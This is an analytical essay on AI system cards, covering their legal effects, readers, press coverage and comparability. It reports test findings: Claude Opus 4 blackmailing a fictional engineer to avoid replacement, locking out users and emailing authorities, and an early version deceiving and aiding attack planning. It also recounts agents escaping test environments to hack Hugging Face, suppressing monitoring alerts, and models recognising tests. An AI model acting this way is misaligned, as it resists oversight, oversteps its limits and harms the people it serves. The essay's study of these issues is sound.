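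The FDA can decide exactly what a boxed warning contains, but it has been less successful at controlling what happens after publication. A doctor might respond to the warning by scheduling an extra appointment or by leaving a patient untreated. The Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy (2019), which worked with the FDA on safety-related label changes, found that it is often unclear how these changes affect doctors, patients and the number of injuries.

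## Do long disclosures protect the firms that publish them?

A disclosure can help a firm in court when somebody claims the firm never warned them of a risk. It can also hurt the firm if a statement in it turns out to be false, or if it proves that the firm knew about a danger. The protection is best established for companies that make forecasts to investors, and is still mostly theoretical for system cards. No court seems to have accepted a system card as a defence, and plaintiffs have already used one against the company that published it.

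### How a disclosure becomes a defence

Privacy notices protect companies through consent. In *Smith v. Facebook* (2018), users complained that Facebook had tracked their visits to cancer websites. An American appeals court rejected their claims because they had agreed to policies that described such tracking in general terms. The court considered what a reasonable person would understand from the policies, whether or not anyone had read them. A company therefore has a reason to describe every practice it uses or might adopt.

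Publishing more documents can also hurt a company by raising the risk that two of them conflict. Google described broad data collection in its general privacy policy, but in a separate notice it told users of its Chrome browser that they could keep certain information from Google by not turning on syncing. In *Calhoun v. Google* (2024), an appeals court revived a lawsuit by Chrome users because the lower court had not asked how an ordinary person would understand the documents together.

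American securities law offers a more explicit defence. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally cannot sue over a wrong forecast if the company identified it as a forecast and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. This protection is called the safe harbour. Suppose a company predicts 20% growth, then loses its main supplier and sells less than the year before. If it had warned that the supplier might fail, the safe harbour probably covers its forecast. The company cannot know in advance which of 50 possible problems will occur, so it is safest to list all 50. Courts have rejected vague warnings that any company could give, but a very long list can still be specific.

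Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug manufacturer normally fulfils its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor who prescribes the drug. A patient who suffers liver damage will struggle to win a failure-to-warn claim if the label clearly warned doctors of it, even if the patient never saw the label. The patient usually also has to show that a better warning would have changed the doctor's decision. Adding another side effect to the label costs the manufacturer almost nothing and may prevent a future claim.

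### Hiding a fact by adding text

Some firms may go further and use length to hide bad news. Schulz argues in *Information Flooding* (2015) that firms deliberately surround unwelcome facts with so much irrelevant material that customers give up looking. If a customer sues, the firm can reply that it disclosed the fact. Schulz points out that the law, social norms and the market punish firms for disclosing too little, but seldom for disclosing too much.

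The main example is Wells Fargo, which changed the order in which it deducted customers' payments. Taking the largest payments first emptied accounts sooner and let the bank charge more overdraft fees. Veronica Gutierrez, an 18-year-old customer, overdrew her account by $49 in an afternoon and paid $111 in fees. She would have owed $22 under the old policy. The change increased the bank's profits by about $500 million a year. Wells Fargo claimed it had told customers about the new order, but the disclosure was a single bullet point in a 60-page agreement. Customers testified that they had not read the agreement because it was so long.

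The defence failed. The judge found that the bank had gone "to great lengths to bury the words", and that it had adopted the new order only to collect more fees. An appeals court later threw out part of the ruling but upheld the finding that Wells Fargo had misled its customers. Schulz also cites other lines of cases in which judges recognized that a firm had overwhelmed people with information.

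Showing that flooding is common is much harder. Schulz cites research in which companies with poor environmental records tended to report more about their environmental performance, but those companies also had more to explain. Annual reports grew largely because of new rules, and a lawyer who adds a paragraph out of caution is not trying to deceive anyone. Still, a serious test result on page 140 of a system card is easy to miss, whether or not the developer meant to hide it.

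### An experiment on conflicts of interest

Disclosure might even make the discloser behave worse. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students estimated the value of the coins in a jar. They saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, but each received advice from another student who had examined it closely. The estimators earned more for being accurate. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. The researchers told some estimators about their adviser's conflict of interest and hid it from others.

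Advisers with a hidden conflict of interest suggested higher values than advisers without one, and advisers whose conflict was disclosed suggested even higher values. People who were told about the conflict discounted the advice too little, so they made worse estimates than people who weren't told, and their advisers earned more.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers who expect people to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. Advisers may also feel less guilty about giving biased advice once they have warned people about it.

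The result only partly applies to companies. A company does not feel guilt, although its employees may, and many people review a system card before publication. The students also gave their advice in a short experiment, without having to consider their reputation or a regulator. Strategic exaggeration seems more likely to apply, since a developer that expects readers to distrust its safety claims could state them more strongly.

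The advisers disclosed a motive, whereas a system card mainly reports test results. The closest equivalent would be a statement that the developer designed and graded its own tests. Disclosing this might make the developer feel free to grade them generously, but nobody seems to have tested that. In later experiments, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they would have to disclose it. A developer can similarly reduce its conflict by bringing in external evaluators, so disclosure might have a better effect on it than on the students.

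### How a disclosure creates liability

Regulators and customers can hold a firm to what it publishes, as the FTC did in its privacy cases. A warning can also mislead if the harm it describes has already happened. In its 2016 annual report, Facebook told investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data, although it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained such data. The SEC accused Facebook of presenting a known event as a possibility, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $100 million. Investors sued over similar statements, and an appeals court let their case continue in 2023. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question.

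A firm that discloses a risk can still be held liable if its warning is too weak. Diana Levine lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth. The FDA-approved label included a warning that gangrene could follow if the drug entered an artery, but no instruction to avoid the riskier method of injection. A jury found the warning inadequate. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the verdict and ruled that FDA approval did not block her claim.

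### Does the protection outweigh the exposure?

The answer differs between the three fields, and the evidence is thinner than the confidence of lawyers would suggest.

| Field | Main protection | Main exposure | Evidence that more text protects the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy notices | Users' consent | Claims of deception | Court rulings in both directions |
| Securities filings | Safe harbour for forecasts | Claims over false or misleading statements | Some direct evidence, for risk factors |
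| Drug labels | Warning to the doctor | Claims that the warning was too weak | Good for serious risks, only argued for long lists |

The best evidence comes from research on securities filings. In *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2021), Cazier, McMullin and Treu examined how judges and SEC staff had assessed companies' risk factors. They found that longer sections with more boilerplate were less likely to be judged inadequate, although the SEC has for years asked companies to write shorter, more specific ones. This does not prove a net benefit. The safe harbour for forward-looking statements applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still act, and it does not cover false statements about the present.

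Privacy notices may protect firms on balance, but this has only been argued, not demonstrated. A user's consent sometimes defeats a lawsuit, but a promise in the same notice can support another one. On drug labels, a clear warning of a serious risk plainly helps the manufacturer, but listing a 300th minor side effect helps only if someone sues over it, which may never happen.

To settle whether long disclosures protect firms, researchers would have to compare the total legal costs of firms with long disclosures to those of similar firms with short ones. They do not seem to have done this in any of these fields.

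### Could a risk listed in a system card serve as a defence?

The older defences fit system cards poorly. People who sign up for a chatbot agree to its terms of service, but developers do not normally ask them to agree to the system card. The safe harbour covers forecasts to investors, while a card mostly reports what a developer found in tests.

Failure-to-warn law is a closer match. Suppose a developer reports in a card that its model sometimes encourages delusions in long conversations, and a user is later harmed in that way. The developer could argue that it disclosed the danger, but a court would probably ask whether the warning was likely to reach the user. A paragraph on page 90 of a separate document is unlikely to reach them. Chatbot users also have no equivalent of a doctor to read the card and decide whether the product is suitable for them.

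The argument is stronger when a developer sells access to a company that builds its own product on the model. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, California's Supreme Court explained that a supplier can sometimes meet its duty by warning a knowledgeable buyer and reasonably relying on that buyer to warn others. A system card could be part of such a warning, particularly if the contract referred to it.

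Even a perfect warning would not necessarily defeat a claim that the product's design was defective. The families who brought *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* and *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) each allege defective design, failure to warn and negligence. A warning to users also does not defeat a claim by someone who never used the product.

In a negligence case, a card could help either side. A developer might use 65 pages of alignment tests to show that it took reasonable care, while the plaintiff could use the same pages to show that the developer knew about the risk and released the model anyway. Much would then depend on how the developer responded to the risk. A card that reports a risk and an effective safeguard against it is better evidence for the defence than one that reports the risk alone.

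### Lawsuits that use developers' own words

The Raine case shows how a plaintiff can use a system card. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to PPC Land, his parents' complaint cites OpenAI's GPT-5 system card as evidence that OpenAI had inadequately tested GPT-4o, the model Adam used. GPT-4o had a perfect score on one self-harm test that used single questions. The complaint contrasts this with its much lower score in longer conversations, which are closer to how Adam used it.

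OpenAI published that card in August 2025, four months after Adam's death, so it could not have warned him, and it does not prove what the company knew in April. But the parents can use it to argue that a better test was possible. This gives developers a reason not to retest old models with better methods, because the results may become evidence against them.

The *First Amended Complaint* also cites OpenAI's other publications, including its claim that its moderation tool can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. The parents allege that the system flagged 377 messages without ever ending a conversation. The high published score may be good marketing, but it also supports their argument that the company could have intervened.

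State governments are making similar arguments. Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, includes a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an incident in July, when the company's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public by describing its test environments as secure and its monitoring as robust. The state also uses OpenAI's own warnings against it, arguing that the company knew what could happen because it had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

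OpenAI has cited its publications in its own defense. A spokesperson said the company had responded to the incident with an "extensive and transparent effort" that included detailed technical and independent reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state cites later OpenAI reports, including one on agents that could suppress monitoring alerts, as evidence of continuing danger.

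California bases its two claims on its older unfair competition law and on the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community. Neither is a direct claim under the state's new AI law. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

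### Laws against false and missing statements

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also called SB 53, applies more directly to system cards. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also be truthful about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and private citizens cannot sue for violations (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

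The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's act with related laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| Law | What can bring a penalty | Maximum fine | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, or breach of the developer's own framework | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
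| New York's RAISE Act | Missing reports or false statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Breach of the act's duties, or incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given to regulators | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

The European fines could be far larger. A fine of 3% would be €600 million for a developer with annual sales of €20 billion. But much of the information the EU requires goes to regulators, not the public, so a false sentence in a public card would not automatically lead to a fine. It could matter if it contradicted what the developer had told the Commission.

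The first public test of SB 53 came a month after it took effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high". At that level, its framework required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place.

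OpenAI defended itself by citing the model's system card, where it had written that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company believed the model lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the card. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

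If a court accepted this kind of clarification, a developer could use its card to narrow a promise just when it had to keep that promise. SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks, but they must publish the new version and justify the change. The Midas Project makes a good point that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, but the good-faith exception might well protect a company that stated its interpretation openly. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The admission supports its claim of good faith but also helps critics who doubt its conclusion.

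The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and does not appear to have announced any penalty since. In August, OpenAI called for California to strengthen its law by requiring the monitoring of models during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

Outsiders often won't be able to tell whether a statement in a card is false, so enforcement may depend on employees. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed making it illegal for a developer to lie about following its framework, partly so that existing whistleblower protections would apply. SB 53 has its own protections for employees who report catastrophic risks.

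These laws reward length less than prospectus rules do. A developer that gets something wrong on a voluntary topic, such as model welfare, may face a deception claim it could have avoided by leaving the topic out. A lawyer who only wanted to avoid lawsuits would probably shorten most system cards. Motives other than legal caution, including marketing, must therefore explain most of the length of a 200-page card.

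### What securities law adds

Securities law gives investors a claim that chatbot users do not have. Rule 10b-5, the main American antifraud rule, covers misleading statements connected with the purchase or sale of securities, even if they are not in an SEC filing. A misleading system card from a listed company such as Alphabet or Meta could be covered if investors would consider its contents important. The rule also covers private share sales, so unlisted AI developers are not exempt.

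Investors would still have to prove that the company made the false statement knowingly or recklessly, that it mattered to the value of the shares, and that they lost money as a result. A false claim about a model's safety might meet these requirements if the truth led to a recall or a large lawsuit, but it might not if the danger fell entirely on people other than the investors.

A firm is often less exposed to lawsuits if it says nothing. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under securities fraud Rule 10b-5(b). They must point to a statement that the omission made misleading. A developer that says nothing about its safety tests is therefore safer under this rule than one that reports only the tests its model passed.

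The rules become stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. Investors can sue if the registration statement (the filing that includes the prospectus) contains a materially false statement or omits a required fact, and they generally do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. The safe harbour does not cover forecasts made in an initial public offering, so cautionary language protects a company less reliably when it has the most to predict.

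When a developer prepares to go public, investors' lawyers will also be able to compare its prospectus with years of its system cards. If the developer has reported in a card that its agents escaped a test environment, it cannot safely tell investors that such an escape "could" happen. Facebook used similar wording about the misuse of its users' data.

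## Who reads system cards, and what can they do about what they find?

Nobody seems to have counted the readers of system cards. The known readers are mostly researchers, journalists and bloggers, who can publicize a problem but cannot make a developer fix it. Customers can refuse to buy a model and governments can force it off the market, but there is little sign that either group relies on the cards. The clearest improvement so far came from a developer that disliked its own test results and changed how it trained later models.

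### The missing figures

No AI developer appears to publish download figures for its system cards, and no one seems to have run a survey to find out who reads them. Researchers could estimate the readership of annual reports only because the SEC's website logs every request. Developers presumably have similar logs for their own websites and could release them.

The closest research concerns the short model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models for anyone to download. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examines which features of these cards are associated with popular models. The most important features help a practitioner understand a model, try it, trace it to related work and cite it. Of 18 popular cards that the researchers read closely, 12 also discussed intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse. But the study measures popularity by downloads and likes, and people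 can download a model without reading its card.

*When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who says system cards are needed by "people like me", who try to keep track of the technology so that it does not cause major harm. He adds that they are a small minority, and he is probably right. If so, a card helps everyone else only if those few readers can act on it or pass on what they learn.

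### Chatbot users and business customers

People have to decide which chatbot to use and how far to trust it. A card's results on honesty could help with both decisions, but the card is not part of the sign-up process, so most users would have to look for it. Hardly any shoppers open even a software licence. A user who finds something worrying can switch to another chatbot, but may not know whether its developer ran the same test.

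A company that builds a product on a model has more use for a card because it decides what the model may do. For example, in tests described in the Claude 4 card, Claude Opus 4 often took drastic action when it had control of a computer, discovered serious wrongdoing by its users and had instructions such as "take initiative". It locked users out of systems or sent mass emails to journalists and the police. Anthropic warned that the model might act on incomplete or misleading information, and advised caution with such instructions.

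A company that read this warning could delete a phrase from its instructions, or require a person to approve the model's emails. Nobody seems to have studied whether companies did either, or how business customers use system cards.

### Government buyers and the GovAI FactSheet

There is better evidence on how governments use a shorter kind of AI disclosure. American cities and counties buy most of their AI systems from private vendors. The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments formed in 2023, wrote a form, the AI FactSheet, to help governments choose between systems. Vendors answer 23 open-ended questions about a system's purpose, data, performance and oversight. Hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public bodies have used the form.

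For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and analyzed 39 completed forms. Agency staff wanted evidence that a system was safe and suited their needs. Some asked what data the vendor had used to train it, whether it would keep learning from the city's own data and how it might change later. Others cared less about such details. A finance specialist in a small city said, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know how the product would solve the problem.

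Two of the researchers scored the forms on a three-point scale developed by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for.

| Topic | Example from a vendor's form | Result for the 39 forms |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and its limits | A tool to detect urban blight | 16 received the highest score |
| Training data | "tens of thousands of images" | 22 received the lowest score |
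| Performance | "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" | 21 contained no results |

Of the 21 forms without performance results, 18 mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no number. None of the results in the other forms came from a publicly available dataset, so a city could not repeat the test or compare two products on it.

### Why vendors treated the form as marketing

The coalition publishes many of the completed forms in a searchable registry, where a form may be a customer's first contact with a product. One vendor told the researchers that it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". Another saw the form as a chance to show how its product differed from the competition. So vendors used the forms to promise to "revolutionize government operations" and to offer "tireless" support. One vendor answered the question about performance by claiming a 70% to 90% reduction in the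 time needed to write reports, which is useful to know but doesn't show how many mistakes the reports contained.

Vendors also had reasons to leave things out. Competitors could read a public form, and some vendors feared that public-records laws would make public anything they wrote to a government agency. Other vendors lacked the information, many because they had built their products on a model from a company such as OpenAI and could not see how that company had trained it. The coalition mainly checked whether forms were complete, so a vague answer carried little risk.

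Kuehnert and colleagues still found the form useful for starting a conversation. If a vendor writes that people review the system's output for bias, an official can ask who they are and what they check. An agency can then try the product on a small scale or refuse to buy it. The researchers recommend that the coalition not base its planned quality certification on the forms alone.

Sellers write both FactSheets and system cards for the public, including customers and competitors, so the incentives behind them are similar. But a FactSheet is a set of short answers, often from a firm that did not train the underlying model, while a long system card comes from the model's developer and may contain hundreds of test results, some of them embarrassing. The gaps in the FactSheets are therefore weak evidence that system cards have the same gaps.

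The study is more informative about buyers. Both vendors and officials acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed technical disclosures, and a 200-page card requires far more expertise than 23 answers. But a card could fill one gap in the forms. A city official could ask which model a product uses, then read that model's card or ask a specialist to read it. The official would still need separate evidence that the product itself works.

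The mixture of readers causes trouble for both documents. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) point out that investors, governments, campaigners and researchers need different information because they make different decisions. A benchmark score may help a researcher or a customer but mean little to an investor. Allison-Hope and Wallace have a professional stake in the subject, since Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that drafts recommendations on corporate AI disclosure, and Allison-Hope consults for it. But the FactSheet interviews support their view. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool built on the same idea. It presents one set of test records in a technical version for researchers and a plain-language version for regulators and other non-specialists.

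### A few people who read the whole card

Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews are the best-known attempt to read system cards for other people. Campsie and colleagues praise them for reconstructing the evidence and its caveats, but also see the work they require as a sign of how hard the cards have become to follow. Other intermediaries are quicker. For example, the programmer Simon Willison recommended the Claude 4 card on his blog three days after its release, calling Anthropic's cards "always worth a look" and comparing this one to science fiction.

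Specialist organizations can dispute a card's conclusions as well as explain them. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argues that alignment assessments are less reliable than developers suggest in system cards. One reason is that a model may recognize a test and behave differently.

Unlike an investment analyst, a blogger who finds a serious problem deep in a system card gains little more than attention, and nobody has to pay for the next review. So if one or two of these readers changed jobs or lost interest, parts of a card might go unexamined. If many journalists relied on the same review, its mistakes would spread. Even committed readers sometimes skip parts of a long card.

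### The blackmail test in the news

Journalists reach far more people than these reviewers do, but they have less space for caveats. The most famous finding in any system card probably comes from the blackmail test that Anthropic described in the Claude 4 card in May 2025.

For this test, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to the company's emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as sharing the model's values, and more often when they implied that it did not.

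Anthropic had deliberately left the model only two options, blackmailing the engineer or accepting its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% figure therefore doesn't show how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

Some early articles conveyed this better than others. Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived" and noted that the model had no ethical way out. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gave the 84% figure in its headline without mentioning the forced choice. The headline also described the finished model as more deceptive than any other the testers had studied. Apollo Research, an outside testing company, had found this in an early version that Anthropic later changed.

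Reports also differed on why Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) explained that the main reason was the risk that the model might help someone make nuclear or biological weapons. The Decoder's article first linked the safeguards to the blackmail and escape attempts, then described the safeguards' real purpose in the next paragraph.

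The story changed further as people retold it. At a House hearing on competition with China, Representative Neal Dunn asked about Claude's attempt to blackmail "the chief engineer", according to an account that Mowshowitz quotes in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. The card mentions an engineer, but not a chief engineer. A year after the original test, Fortune (2026) wrote that Claude had "blackmailed users", though the victims were all fictional.

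The most misleading impression was probably that only Claude behaved this way. In a follow-up study, Anthropic's researchers put 16 models from several developers through similar scenarios. In June, Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for both Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Anyone who switched from Claude to one of these models because of the headlines would have gained little. xAI does not appear to have published a card for Grok 3, so journalists had no such finding to report when the model came out.

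Critics also attacked the research itself. Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, called the follow-up study "irresponsible". He claimed that the researchers had revised their prompt more than 200 times to get a headline-grabbing result. He was right that the scenario left the model little choice, but Anthropic had already disclosed this about the original test. Although the test was contrived, it still revealed a real weakness in the model's training.

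### What Anthropic changed afterwards

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic investigated the blackmail. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, with hardly any examples of the model using tools, such as an email account, to carry out a task by itself. The researchers concluded that on such tasks the model fell back on patterns from its earlier training on general text, which probably included science fiction about dangerous AI.

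The researchers tried the obvious remedy, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation. This lowered the rate of bad behavior only from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked with much less data and also improved the model's behavior in a broader set of tests.

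According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation. That score is less impressive for Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 had the same kind of training and scored close to zero, but Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that it still misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Published hospital death rates were similarly misleading when hospitals improved them by avoiding very sick patients. The later Claude models did not have this training, so their scores are better evidence of a real improvement.

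Anthropic clearly changed its training because of what it found, but it is much less clear whether publishing the finding made any difference. The company knew about the blackmail before it published the card. The headlines may have made the problem more urgent, or Anthropic might have fixed it just as quickly without them.

### Two cases from 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI cited GPT-5.3-Codex's system card to defend itself against the Midas Project. This dispute was more technical than the blackmail story. It was about the wording of OpenAI's safety framework, so there was less for news reports to distort. The Midas Project got a public explanation, but apparently nothing more.

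A far more drastic intervention that year seems to have had little to do with a system card. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released days earlier. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

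Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The company described the problem as narrow and said it had not received a detailed written explanation. The Washington Post reported that members of Congress from both parties asked officials what analysis they had done before issuing the order. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after working with Anthropic to review Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the models' system card prompted the order or helped end it.

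Governments have also acted on other kinds of information. OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. In August, House Democrats demanded explanations from OpenAI and Anthropic and called for hearings (Reuters, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, 2026). They were responding to the companies' disclosures that AI agents had broken out of security tests and hacked into other companies' systems.

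Regulators can ask a developer for evidence that it would never publish and test a model themselves, so they have less need for a public card. The card may be more useful to them as a record of what the developer claimed, especially now that California can penalize false statements about catastrophic risks.

### How rival developers respond

Rival developers probably read system cards closely, since a card may reveal a new test, a safeguard that works or a capability they have not yet matched. They can copy a test or a safeguard within months. Before the Claude 4 launch, Michael Gerstenhaber, a product lead at Anthropic, told Goldman that the company shared its safety standards partly to put "pressure on all the labs".

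Goldman feared that a backlash against Anthropic for its openness might lead other companies to reveal less. But the article's examples of secrecy came before the blackmail headlines. Google had published its Gemini 2.5 Pro card weeks late, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a card because the company did not consider it a frontier model.

Other developers have not visibly cut back on disclosure since. Google and OpenAI still publish cards, and Campsie and colleagues note that Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model with extensive documentation. New laws may explain this as much as pressure from competitors does. Counting cards would also miss a developer that kept publishing but left out its most embarrassing results.

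### Does writing a card change the developer?

Claude Opus 4 improved a good deal between its first tests and its release. Early versions readily helped plan terrorist attacks when instructed to. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left a dataset out of training. It restored the data and made other changes, which it believed largely solved the problem. Apollo Research had advised against deploying the early version it tested, even inside Anthropic.

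These improvements came from testing, which a developer could do without publishing anything. But a team that must describe its results to outsiders has an extra reason to test properly and fix what it finds. Water suppliers apparently behaved this way when they knew they had to report contaminants. To confirm the effect for AI, researchers would need to compare developers that publish with developers that test just as thoroughly in private, and the second group would be very hard to study.

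Publication can also affect future models directly, a problem drug companies and banks don't face with their disclosures. AI models train on huge amounts of internet text, including reports about AI. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes imitated a deceptive AI from a study Anthropic had published, probably because its training data included transcripts from the study. For their blackmail experiments, Kutasov and colleagues chose models that had finished their initial training before the follow-up study came out, so that the models could not have learned about the test. A newer model might recognize such a famous test, which would make a good score less reassuring.

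### Would more criticism help?

Outside critics might improve judgement inside the companies. If a developer ever releases an AI that escapes human control, most of its employees will probably have believed it was safe, perhaps on flimsy evidence. An outsider without the same deadlines and loyalties may notice that a conclusion does not follow from the tests. Critics can also look for other explanations of a result, or ask a test's designers whether the developer has interpreted it correctly. A developer that expects such criticism has reason to put more work into its card, and more reason to reduce any risk it expects to have to admit.

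Some supporters of closer scrutiny nevertheless expect system cards to get worse. Developers may hand much of the writing to AI systems that are just good enough for people to stop checking their work carefully. To save time, they may test early versions of a model instead of the one they release. They are also likely to have more secrets to protect. These supporters worry most that developers will have a stronger motive to mislead as the risks grow, because an honest card could lead a government to slow them down. Outsiders would also have less time to study a card before any harm occurred.

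This forecast is speculative, and other trends could make cards better. AI systems could run more experiments and read far more transcripts than people can, and greater danger would attract more scrutiny. But developers were already relying on tests of early versions in 2025. Apollo tested only an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had no results from the same tests for the released model and inferred from other tests that the problem was largely gone.

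Criticism can also punish a company for disclosing more than its competitors, because critics can easily attack a weak argument in a published card but have little to quote from a developer that publishes nothing. If a poor card attracts more hostility than a missing one, developers are safer publishing less. Critics can reduce this danger by asking competitors the same question. For instance, someone who thinks Anthropic's blackmail test was too contrived can also ask whether Google and OpenAI ran a better one before releasing their own models, and what they found.

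## Can readers compare and check what system cards say?

Readers can often compare a system card with the same developer's previous card, but rarely with a competitor's. They can check even less of what a card says, because the developer keeps most of the evidence private. A few outside organizations test models around the time of release, and their results give some idea of how much other readers have to take on trust.

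### Comparing cyber capability

Developers count different things when they test a model's skill at cyberattack, though this should be one of the easier risks to compare, because a tester can count the flaws a model finds in software or the networks it breaks into. The figures below come from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra.

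| Model | What the developer reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Share of 1,829 published software flaws that the model found again | 89.6% |
| GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | Serious, previously unknown flaws that the model found in the Firefox browser | 81 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Level on OpenAI's own risk scale | Critical |

A reader cannot tell from these results which model is best at hacking. Anthropic's figure is a share of a fixed list, and some of those flaws may have been easier to find because the model's training data described them. OpenAI's 81 cannot be converted to a share because nobody knows how many serious flaws Firefox still contains. "Critical" means that, with the right tools and access, a model can find and exploit new flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic does not grade its models on that scale.

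Both companies' models have searched Firefox for bugs, but their counts are still not comparable. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures. He also said each round of work with Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs. A model that searches later could therefore find fewer bugs even if it is more skilled.

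Developers can also use the same benchmark to measure different things. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic lists ExploitGym among its tests of attack skill. One section of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card instead covers whether the model declines to exploit a honeypot, a planted trap, while working on difficult ExploitGym problems.

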